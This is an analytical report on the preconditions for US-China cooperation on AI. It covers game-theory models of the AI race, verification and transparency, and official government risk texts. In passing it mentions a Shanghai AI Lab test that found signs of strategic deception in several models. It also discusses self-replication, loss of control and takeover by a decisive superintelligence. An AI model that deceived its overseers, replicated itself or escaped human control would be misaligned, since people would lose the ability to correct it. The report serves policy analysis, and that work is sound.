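# What states need in order to sustain cooperation on AI: shared views of risk, information-sharing and transparency

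## What cooperation between states on AI means, and what counts as a precondition

International cooperation on artificial intelligence covers what governments do jointly, or separately by agreement, to manage the risks of AI. It ranges from conversations between officials to binding limits on what anyone may build. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, so cooperation matters most between the United States and China, which are also each other's main rivals. The two states share some fears. A criminal group could use a model to attack a hospital network in either country, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct, would not be confined to one country. They also fear each other, because both expect AI to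 bring economic and military power.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in Shenzhen on how armed forces use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but the two governments have not agreed to any limits on AI development.

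Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before, mostly out of self-interest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give several reasons. Some risks are too large for any one government to manage alone, such as money laundering through cryptocurrency, which the United States and China have agreed to combat jointly. A state that is ahead may also gain by sharing a safety device. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Rivals may also want fewer surprises, which was the purpose of the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost more than one country will pay.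 Cost-sharing has little bearing on frontier AI while companies pay for most of it themselves, but the other motives still apply.

### From talking to mutual limits

Bucknall and colleagues split cooperation into coordination, where parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue common goals separately, and collaboration, where they do the work jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed that they meant to steer AI toward good uses. Their example of collaboration is a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. The split is useful, but it leaves out how much a government has to give up. The forms of cooperation, ranked roughly from least to most given up, are talking, exchanging safety information, warning of incidents, sharing tests and standards, and agreeing to mutual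 limits.

Talking is the least demanding form of cooperation. It requires officials with a mandate to speak, an agenda both sides can accept, and leaders who are politically able to let their officials be seen meeting. Neither government has to believe the other, reveal anything or change what its companies build.

A government that shares safety information gives a rival something of value, so it needs to find information that will make the rival more careful without helping it get ahead. Permissive action links, which guard against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, met that test because the early ones were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Much AI safety work is harder to share on those terms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it toward the preferred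 ones, makes a model both better behaved and more capable. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon touch on knowledge that governments guard. Bucknall and colleagues add that a joint project may let one partner plant a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in shared infrastructure. They find research on verification methods and common protocols better suited to cooperation between rivals than most other research, though they do not claim to have identified the best areas.

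Warning of incidents needs less science and more preparation. The two sides have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, which Berkowitz noted was unclear for the new US-China channel. The receiving side needs someone with authority to answer, and the sender has to be willing to admit a failure that may embarrass it or expose a weakness. Governments have to give these warnings when they least want to talk, though a warning is arguably easier than exchanging research because it takes only a few sentences.

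Common tests and standards require agreement about method. An American test result is useful to a Chinese official only if both countries measure the same thing in the same way and companies give the testers access. Allies can manage this, but rivals have the added problem that a test of dangerous abilities also measures strength. The Open Skies Treaty addressed a similar problem with detailed rules. Aircraft could carry only agreed sensors of fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the plane before take-off or supply its own aircraft.

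Mutual limits are the most demanding form of cooperation, but the difficulty depends largely on what they limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Shenzhen understanding, that is a limit on use, and a state can accept it while building the most powerful system it can. A limit on development might be a ceiling on compute (the computing power used to train and run models) or pacing, which means deliberately holding the growth of capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. Either would require a state to give up or postpone something it could have had, even though its rival might secretly continue. So the parties would need an agreed measure of what is being limited, a way to verify compliance, a response to breaches, and some assurance about countries that have not signed.

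Cooperation between states is different from cooperation between people in rival states, which is far more common. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than those of any other two countries. By Bucknall and colleagues' count, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign author. Academics work together for each other's expertise, and companies do so to find suppliers or markets. These ties can make it easier for governments to cooperate later, but they do not commit governments to doing so.

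### Robust cooperation, and three meanings of "precondition"

Cooperation is robust if it continues when relations worsen, governments change or one side pulls ahead. When relations are bad, any contact with the rival hurts a leader politically at home. A new government may see no merit in its predecessor's agreement, and a state that has pulled ahead may come to see the agreement as the one thing holding it back. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, but the partnership on the International Space Station survived the break in relations over Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An agreement that two leaders reached on good terms a few months ago does not yet show whether their cooperation is robust.

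People who discuss what such cooperation requires use the word "precondition" for claims of very different strength.

- A *necessary* condition is one without which cooperation cannot happen. Nobody wins a raffle without a ticket, though most people with tickets win nothing.
- Conditions are *jointly sufficient* if together they guarantee the result. A safe-deposit box opens when the customer's key and the bank's key both turn, and neither key will do alone.
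- A *merely helpful* condition makes cooperation likelier. A common language helps neighbours to get on, but some manage without one and others quarrel in it.

Claims that a condition is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful require different evidence. A single case of cooperation without a condition shows that it was not necessary. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways of checking nuclear tests in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, and that work helped arms control, so an end to rivalry cannot be necessary for technical cooperation. Relations were already thawing by then, however, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what is possible in the worst years. A single failure with every condition in place would show that the conditions are not sufficient. Showing that a condition merely helps requires comparing many cases with and without it,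 and the history of great-power arms control offers few.

Helpful conditions can also substitute for one another. A seller who does not trust a buyer, for example, can ask for cash in advance. A condition may also be necessary for one form of cooperation but not for another. Two governments can talk for years without any way to check what they tell each other, but they could hardly limit AI development without one.

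### Two games

What a state needs before it will cooperate depends on what it could gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this. In both, states A and B each decide whether to hold back on AI or race. The numbers show how each state ranks the outcomes, with A's ranking first.

In the *prisoner's dilemma* each side does better by defecting, here by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation:

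| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Reassurance does not help here, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

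In the *stag hunt* each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if it does not. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any one of them can desert to catch a hare:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice is to do whatever B does, so reassuring A that B will hold back can be enough to secure cooperation. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 1. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Other payoffs in this game would change the threshold, but there would still be one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach.

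People disagree about which game describes AI. The prisoner's dilemma above comes from *Against racing to AGI*, in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use it to set out a view they reject, that a state should hurry to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They then revise the payoffs. They cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race raises the risk of catastrophe. They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, so a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never the worse choice. A state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. The revised game is therefore on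 the border of a stag hunt, and becomes one only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a reason to think so, that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they don't include it in their payoffs.

Even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if the two sides play it repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races in every round after that. With the payoffs in the first table, a state that cheats gains one point a round until it is discovered (4 instead of 3) and loses one point a round afterwards (2 instead of 3). Cheating is worthwhile only if the state gives more weight to the rounds before discovery than to all the rounds after it, so cooperation depends heavily on quick detection. The argument fails if a state can win outright before anyone notices it cheating, because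 no later rounds remain in which to punish it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a lead in AI could be decisive.

### Transparency, verification and trust

Transparency, verification and trust are distinct, though the words are often used interchangeably. Transparency is how much one side can see of what the other is doing, and how quickly. Verification is checking with evidence, rather than taking a state's word, that a declaration is true or a commitment is kept. Trust is a state's estimate of how likely its rival is to return cooperation, the *p* in the stag hunt.

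If China declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, the declaration adds to transparency, provided it is true. American inspectors verify it if they count the chips and find 100,000. Whether the United States then expects China to keep to an agreement next year is a matter of trust. The count does not settle this, because inspectors can check only what has already happened.

Transparency, verification and trust can each exist without much of the others. A government may publish a great deal that nobody can confirm. Inspectors might confirm one narrow fact, such as that no training run exceeded an agreed limit, and learn nothing else about the country's AI. More transparency can reduce trust if it reveals that a rival is cheating. Good verification lets states cooperate with less trust, just as a seller who is paid in advance has less need to trust the buyer.

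### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles

During the Cold War, each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos from orbit and track its test flights. Silos had one purpose and didn't move, and the missiles in them took years to replace. AI has almost none of the features that made these missiles easier to monitor.

AI's civilian and military uses overlap. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so the bank can repair them can also find flaws in an enemy's networks, and the same chips can run it for either purpose. A satellite picture of a data centre shows its rough size but little about what goes on inside.

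Private firms also hold most of the information. A defence ministry knows how many missiles it has, but a company is the first to know what its new model can do and how it was trained. That company has commercial secrets to protect and may not have told its own government. A state may therefore need new powers at home to find out what there is to declare before it can be open with a rival.

Software leaves few visible traces. Frontier training currently needs large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms do not depend on any large site. They expect that more efficient methods, better chips and training spread over many places will eventually make it possible to go beyond today's frontier without large data centres. A trained model is also a set of files that can be copied, and in 2025 they judged that AI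 companies could not stop a determined state from stealing one. That state would then have the capability without having carried out the training run that inspectors were looking for.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call AI "a moving target" in contrast to nuclear weapons. Negotiators who spent three years on a missile treaty could expect the missiles to change little in that time. AI capabilities change within months, and a fixed limit on compute permits stronger models every year as methods improve.

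Poor visibility into a rival's AI development is dangerous even when states have no agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that wrongly concludes that a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at it. The state may make this mistake because the rival has begun to hide its work.

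## How beliefs about risk and reward decide whether states can cooperate

Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what their governments believe, because nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence (AI far above human ability in nearly all fields) would do for its owner or to everyone else. Each government has to judge how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, how much better it is to finish first than second, and how far apart the two sides are in the race. It will act on these judgements even though all of them may be badly wrong.

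### A worked example

The numbers in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. Two evenly matched states each choose whether to pause or race. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, neither gets ahead and each gets 0.5. If there is a catastrophe, each gets −C. At C = 0, catastrophe is no worse than defeat, and at C = 3, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is three times the drop from victory to defeat.

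The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race and 15% if one races alone. A lone racer that avoids catastrophe wins 90% of the time, and two racers that avoid it have even odds. State A's average payoffs are then:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | 0.085 − 0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.4 − 0.2C |

The figure 0.765, for example, is the 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe times the 90% chance of then winning.

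If B pauses, A does better by racing when 0.765 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, or C is below about 1.8. If B races, A does better by pausing only when 0.085 − 0.15C is more than 0.4 − 0.2C, or C is above 6.3. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.8 and a stag hunt when C is between 1.8 and 6.3. When C is above 6.3, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

At C = 3, where the game is a stag hunt, the payoffs are 0.5 for a mutual pause, 0.315 for racing alone, −0.2 for a mutual race and −0.365 for pausing alone. If *p* is the chance that B will pause, pausing is worth 0.5*p* − 0.365(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 0.315*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*). Pausing is better when *p* is above about 47%. So even a government that considers catastrophe far worse than defeat will race if it thinks its rival is somewhat more likely to race than to pause.

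Narrowing the gap between winning and losing has much the same effect as increasing fear. Suppose the technology spreads, so that losing is worth 0.3 and a mutual pause, still halfway between losing and winning, is worth 0.65. The thresholds then fall from 1.8 and 6.3 to about 0.9 and 4.1.

The gap between the rivals gives them different thresholds for joining a pause. A leader that expects to win 98% of the time when it races alone will not join until C reaches about 2.2, while a laggard that puts its own chance at 70% will join from about 0.6. These thresholds assume that a pause gives both sides an equal share of the future. If a pause preserves the leader's advantage, the leader has less reason to race and the laggard has more.

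*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar division with algebra. In its model, a country that accelerates improves its odds of finishing first, but both countries suffer a shared loss if either accelerates. The prize is the difference in value between finishing first and second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the improvement in odds multiplied by the prize is larger than the shared loss, and has the same two stable outcomes as a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if accelerating alone raised a country's odds from 50% to 90%, the shared loss would have to exceed 40% of the prize before cooperation could be stable.

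In their main model, unlike in the worked example, it is never rational to hold back against a rival who is racing. The shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a state that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. In the worked example, the second racer adds five percentage points of danger, and the threshold at 6.3 exists only because of those five points. Whether unilateral restraint can ever make sense therefore depends on how much danger the second racer adds.

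### When one government is less afraid

So far both states have had the same C. If A instead has a C of 3 and B a C of 1, B does better by racing whatever A does. If A pauses, B gets 0.615 by racing and 0.5 by pausing. If A races, B gets 0.2 by racing and −0.065 by pausing. A can work out that B will race, so it races too, because it would get −0.2 by racing and −0.365 by pausing. Each would have got 0.5 if both had paused.

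One government's low estimate is enough to prevent cooperation, and making the more worried government more worried does not help. If A's C rose above 6.3, A would pause alone while B kept racing, which is closer to surrender than to cooperation. Raising B's estimate above 1.8 would help, so persuasion should focus on the less worried government. A government could also race because it thinks catastrophe is unlikely, not because it thinks catastrophe would be mild. If B put C at 3 but thought catastrophe only a third as likely, it would still race whatever A did.

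Shared fear may not be enough if neither side knows that the other has it. If both governments put C at 3, but each believes there is a 60% chance that the other is unworried, neither can put the chance that the other will pause above 40%. That is below the 47% each needs in order to pause, so both race.

This argument rests more on simple logic than on a developed literature. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way, and they list differing perceptions as a topic for later work. That is a large assumption about Washington and Beijing, whose actual beliefs have to be established with evidence rather than game theory.

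### Why a superintelligence race may be a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should also accept that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from their opponents' assumptions that the first state to build a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. For the advantage to be decisive, the system must arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt slower progress. It must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.

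Three dangers follow from these assumptions:

- *War.* A nuclear-armed rival that sees its deterrent about to fail has reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. A state could avoid this if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try secrecy, though a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time for safety.
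- *Loss of control.* A system that can overwhelm any army is a mortal threat to its own makers if they lose control of it, and the sudden leap that makes it decisive leaves little time to develop controls.
- *Concentration of power.* Whoever controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which could end liberal democracy in the state that was racing to protect it.

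Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built the system, and would build it only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint against a racer. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. But the threshold is low because of the payoff of 10, which they chose for illustration. The worked example is also a stag hunt when C = 3, with a threshold of 47%.

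The argument is persuasive about how bad a loss of control would be, because it assumes a system that can defeat armies. It is weaker on how likely that loss is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability, and argue only that it is higher if the system gives a decisive advantage. A government could accept that the leap will be sudden and still believe that its own engineers would keep the system under control. But the danger of war does not depend on the engineers, so two governments could both want restraint even if only one feared losing control. The third danger deters only governments that value limits on their own power.

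Katzke and Futerman also describe how a state could race to build superintelligence while believing that doing so might destroy humanity. Suppose American leaders think that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if the United States does not build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build, because 10% is less than 20%. They would hold back if assurances lowered their estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10%.

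### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model of two states choosing between a race and a moratorium. Four variables decide the outcome:

- The *capability gap* is the leader's edge in such things as computing power, research and wealth.
- The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all.
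- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1, and it can be larger than 1.
- *Technological uncertainty* determines how far luck, and not capability, decides who wins.

The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one group of answers, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of permanently losing control. In an older survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%.

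The combinations of stable choices give four "worlds". In *preemption* both states race. In *trust* they are in a stag hunt. In *safe harmony* both pause. In *subversion* the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Working through the formulas for two equally capable states gives these boundaries:

| | Both race if catastrophe costs less than | Each pauses, whatever the other does, if it costs more than |
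|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states are in the trust world between the two boundaries. The values in the first row are close to the thresholds in the worked example, though the two models divide the risk differently.

The boundaries depend a good deal on the 15% risk. If the risk is 5% instead, the 1.6 in the first row rises to about 2.9, so catastrophe has to be nearly twice as bad before a moratorium can hold. Racing also gains a state less speed in that case, because the model ties speed to the risk a state accepts, but the lower risk has the larger effect.

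A large gap creates a different problem. If the leader would win nine times in ten when both sides made the same choice, the formulas give subversion for any cost between about 1.0 and 3.7. The leader pauses because it is nearly sure to win without cutting corners, while the laggard gambles. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result in its title that points the same way. In Roussel and colleagues' model, though, the leader keeps its odds of eventually winning even when both states pause. It would give up much more under a treaty that shared the benefits equally, and might then be the one to refuse.

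Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to being in each state's interest than people assume, because the perceived cost of losing control has been rising. Their evidence for this rise is mostly open letters, polls and summits. Like the RAND study, their paper assumes the same cost for both states and leaves unequal beliefs to future work, so it cannot show whether a rise in only one country would be enough.

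### What odds would make cheating rational

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate how confident of winning a state would have to be to secretly break limits it had agreed with another state. The paper is about security hardware built into AI chips, which could let countries check or restrict how a rival uses the chips, but the calculation applies to any agreement that a state could break in secret.

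Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Winning the race is worth at most 1.5, and losing it and catastrophe are both worth 0. The chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe is at least 10%. A state that cheats can therefore expect at most 1.5 × 0.9 times its chance of winning, which is more than 1 only if that chance is above 74%, or odds of about three to one. Aarne and Petrie think such odds very unlikely if the other side can detect cheating quickly and respond, since both would then start the open race at about the same time.

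The threshold for cheating depends most on the value of winning, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would value winning at between 2 and 10, and one content with what it has would value it at close to 1. Cheating becomes worthwhile above a 56% chance of winning if winning is worth 2, and above an 11% chance if it is worth 10. The risk of catastrophe has less effect. Halving it to 5% lowers the threshold only from 74% to 70%. A high enough risk would deter cheating whatever the chance of winning. By Aarne and Petrie's inequality, that risk is one third when winning is worth 1.5, although the formula they print for it gives two thirds.

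Their agreement is stable for a different reason from Katzke and Futerman's. Catastrophe is no worse than defeat in this model, which corresponds to C = 0 in the worked example. The states refrain from cheating because they are satisfied with the status quo, which is worth two thirds of a victory and carries no risk. So a government that fears extinction no more than defeat might keep an agreement because it has a lot to lose. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. Allowing for this would make cheating somewhat more attractive in some cases, because defeat would no longer be the worst outcome.

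A state deciding whether to join an agreement faces the same calculation, except that one side may start well ahead. If the leader expects to win, the state that is behind can offer concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1 to the leader.

### Is the prize really winner-takes-all?

All these models become more favourable to cooperation as the difference between first and second place shrinks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think that theft and sabotage could erase a lead, also doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They compare AI progress to a staircase, on which a state on the thirtieth step might dominate one on the fifteenth but not necessarily one on the twenty-ninth. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and the factories that make them take time to build.

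The usual argument that a small lead in AI would matter is that AI will start to improve itself, so a lead of one step will soon become a lead of fifteen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that progress at that speed would also raise the risk of losing control, and that a state gains nothing from its lead if it loses control of its AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a further doubt from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

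These are good reasons to doubt that the winner will take all, but none is conclusive, and governments will act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Racing may also bring benefits that do not depend on beating anyone, such as medicines or economic growth. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race with this feature. In each round, two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe ones get 1 each, while a lone unsafe developer gets 2.4 and its safe rival gets 0.6. Game theorists call this *deadlock*, because both sides prefer mutual defection and have no reason to want an agreement. The accumulating risk of disaster can turn this race into a dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players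 expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome only when the risk is above about 13%. A government that sees large benefits and a risk of 5% would think things were going well, rather than see itself as caught in a tragic race.

### Do leaders fear shared ruin more than defeat?

In the worked example, cooperation is possible only if C is above 1.8, so leaders have to consider catastrophe a good deal worse than losing. The theory of international relations that Katzke and Futerman borrow from the advocates of racing treats subjugation and extinction alike, as the end of the state, although it seems obvious that leaders would consider extinction worse, since a defeated country still has living citizens.

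History offers some support for this view. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Katzke and Futerman cite an example on the other side. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance. Neither example shows what a government actually decided, since one is a slogan and the other is a scientist speaking for himself.

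Leaders' own interests may also differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American government plays an electoral game on a four-year cycle alongside the international one. Its leaders must then weigh a possible catastrophe in ten years against being accused of weakness next week. If so, the optimists are assuming more than they have shown.

### Does uncertainty favour pausing?

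Roussel and colleagues find that technological uncertainty can make a pause possible. In their model, this uncertainty is about luck in the contest. When it is greater, the winner is harder to predict and a state gains less advantage by racing. This finding is sensible, but they interpret the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, which doesn't fit their formulas because the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so somebody always succeeds.

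Doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible may have very little effect on a state's choice between pausing and racing. Suppose, in the worked example, that there is a 50% chance that nobody can build a superintelligence, and that in that case each side keeps 0.5 whatever it did. This halves both what the state has to fear from a race and what it has to gain. Every difference between pausing and racing is therefore half as large, but none changes sign, and the thresholds stay at 1.8 and 6.3.

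The timing of AGI matters more. When Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds, each with some chance of AGI arriving, the returns from ordinary AI before then also count. If AGI is probably far off, those returns dominate, which makes cooperation easier to sustain if careful development brings higher returns in the meantime than hasty development, and harder if it brings lower ones.

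Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is probably favours racing. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors each estimate a risk, any of them can go ahead alone, and the least cautious therefore determines what happens. Honest disagreement among well-meaning governments would be enough to cause this, and the more their estimates vary, the lower the lowest is likely to be.

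### The sceptics' case, and the reply

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues formally that fear will not stop the race. It adapts economic models of research races, in which firms decide how long to wait before committing, and adds a chance of shared ruin linked to the speed of deployment. When the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy or delay. There is a "suicide region" in which states deploy although they expect to be worse off for it, and a higher risk enlarges that region because states race anyway and more of their races become ruinous. Something similar happens in the worked example at C = 3, where two distrustful states race for an average of −0.2 each, which is worse than certain defeat. The paper also finds that verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the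 end, when one side might break out.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same case more plainly in 2024, in a passage that a later forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes and disputes. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so they will be tempted to race. He thought "breakout" would be too easy for any treaty to be stable when the race was tight. Rendall and colleagues report that he argued elsewhere that a state with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety, which would make racing the responsible choice. They reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use its lead that way.

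Hunter Ash, whom the forum post also quotes, adds that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but safety advocates themselves hold that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. The victim of a secret project would have no chance to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

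The post replies by calculating when building alone stops being worthwhile. It assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds, and that a state that builds alone gains the prize if it keeps control and suffers doom if it does not. Building alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of doom is higher than the value of the prize divided by the sum of that value and the harm of doom. This crossover is at 50% if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, as Ash says. It is at 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and at 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Above the crossover, the game is a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the crossover does not depend on how terrible it would be to lose the race.

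That is correct, and it answers the claim that restraint could be rational only if the risk were at least 50%. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), extends a model of the race to include accumulating risks and also finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The suicide region is less of an obstacle than it seems if both states can pause, because it describes states that expect somebody to deploy even if they themselves do not.

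But the fear of losing still matters, because it determines how much trust a state needs. In the post's model, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance of happening, the race is well within the range that makes it a stag hunt. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should then pause when it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to about 71%. The sceptics may therefore be wrong to call the race a prisoner's dilemma but right that it will happen, since few governments would be 71% confident that a secretive rival will pause if they had only its word.

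## What the United States, China and other states believe about AI's risks and rewards

In the previous section's models, one unworried government was enough to start a race. Whether that describes the real world depends on what the American and Chinese governments believe, which outsiders have to infer from laws, plans, speeches and polls. Both now name many of the same dangers, but they seem further apart on how bad the worst of these would be and on what a state gains by being first. In public, Donald Trump sounds less worried than Xi Jinping.

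### The dangers that governments name

The table compares the main official texts of four governments.

| | United States | China | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main texts** | AI Action Plan (July 2025); executive order and security memorandum (June 2026) | AI Safety Governance Framework (updated September 2025) | AI Act (2024) and its code of practice (July 2025) | AI Framework Act (in force since January 2026) |
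| **Biological and chemical misuse** | Yes, in the plan | Yes | Yes | General duty only |
| **Cyberattack** | Yes, the order's main concern | Yes | Yes | General duty only |
| **Loss of control** | As a research topic, in the plan | Yes, including self-replication | Yes | General duty only |
| **Military use** | Memorandum promotes adoption and orders new rules on autonomous weapons | Separate 2024 statement with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
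| **Commitment** | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release; no licensing | Guidance for developers | Binding duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Binding duties for the largest models |

The US government's main worry is computer security. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the June order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the new access scheme. The standards institute that houses the government's AI testers has only a consultative role, and the order does not directly mention testing.

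Chinese regulators long gave priority to "content security", which means keeping models from producing politically unwelcome text, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay republished by QOSHE. In the 2025 framework, the authorities go well beyond this and warn that AI could make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop and could replicate itself beyond human control. In the essay's judgement, talk about such risks is still more common in China than policy.

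Chinese laboratories have begun to measure these dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas, including cyberattack, self-replication and deception. It found biological and chemical risks in most of the models, and signs that several would deceive strategically, though none crossed the lab's limits for intolerable risk. The QOSHE essay notes that leading American developers have reached similar assessments.

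GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, emphasizes this overlap. It lists four dangers that recur across governments: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds a rough consensus on which models need scrutiny, since South Korea's decree and China's standards both refer to training runs of around 10^26 operations. But some of its evidence comes from sources that cannot commit a state. G42, its example from the United Arab Emirates, is a company, and its main American example of a compute threshold is a draft bill. A shared list also leaves out how likely and how bad each danger is, and those numbers decided the game in the worked example. Two states could list the same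 danger even if only one of them would act to reduce it.

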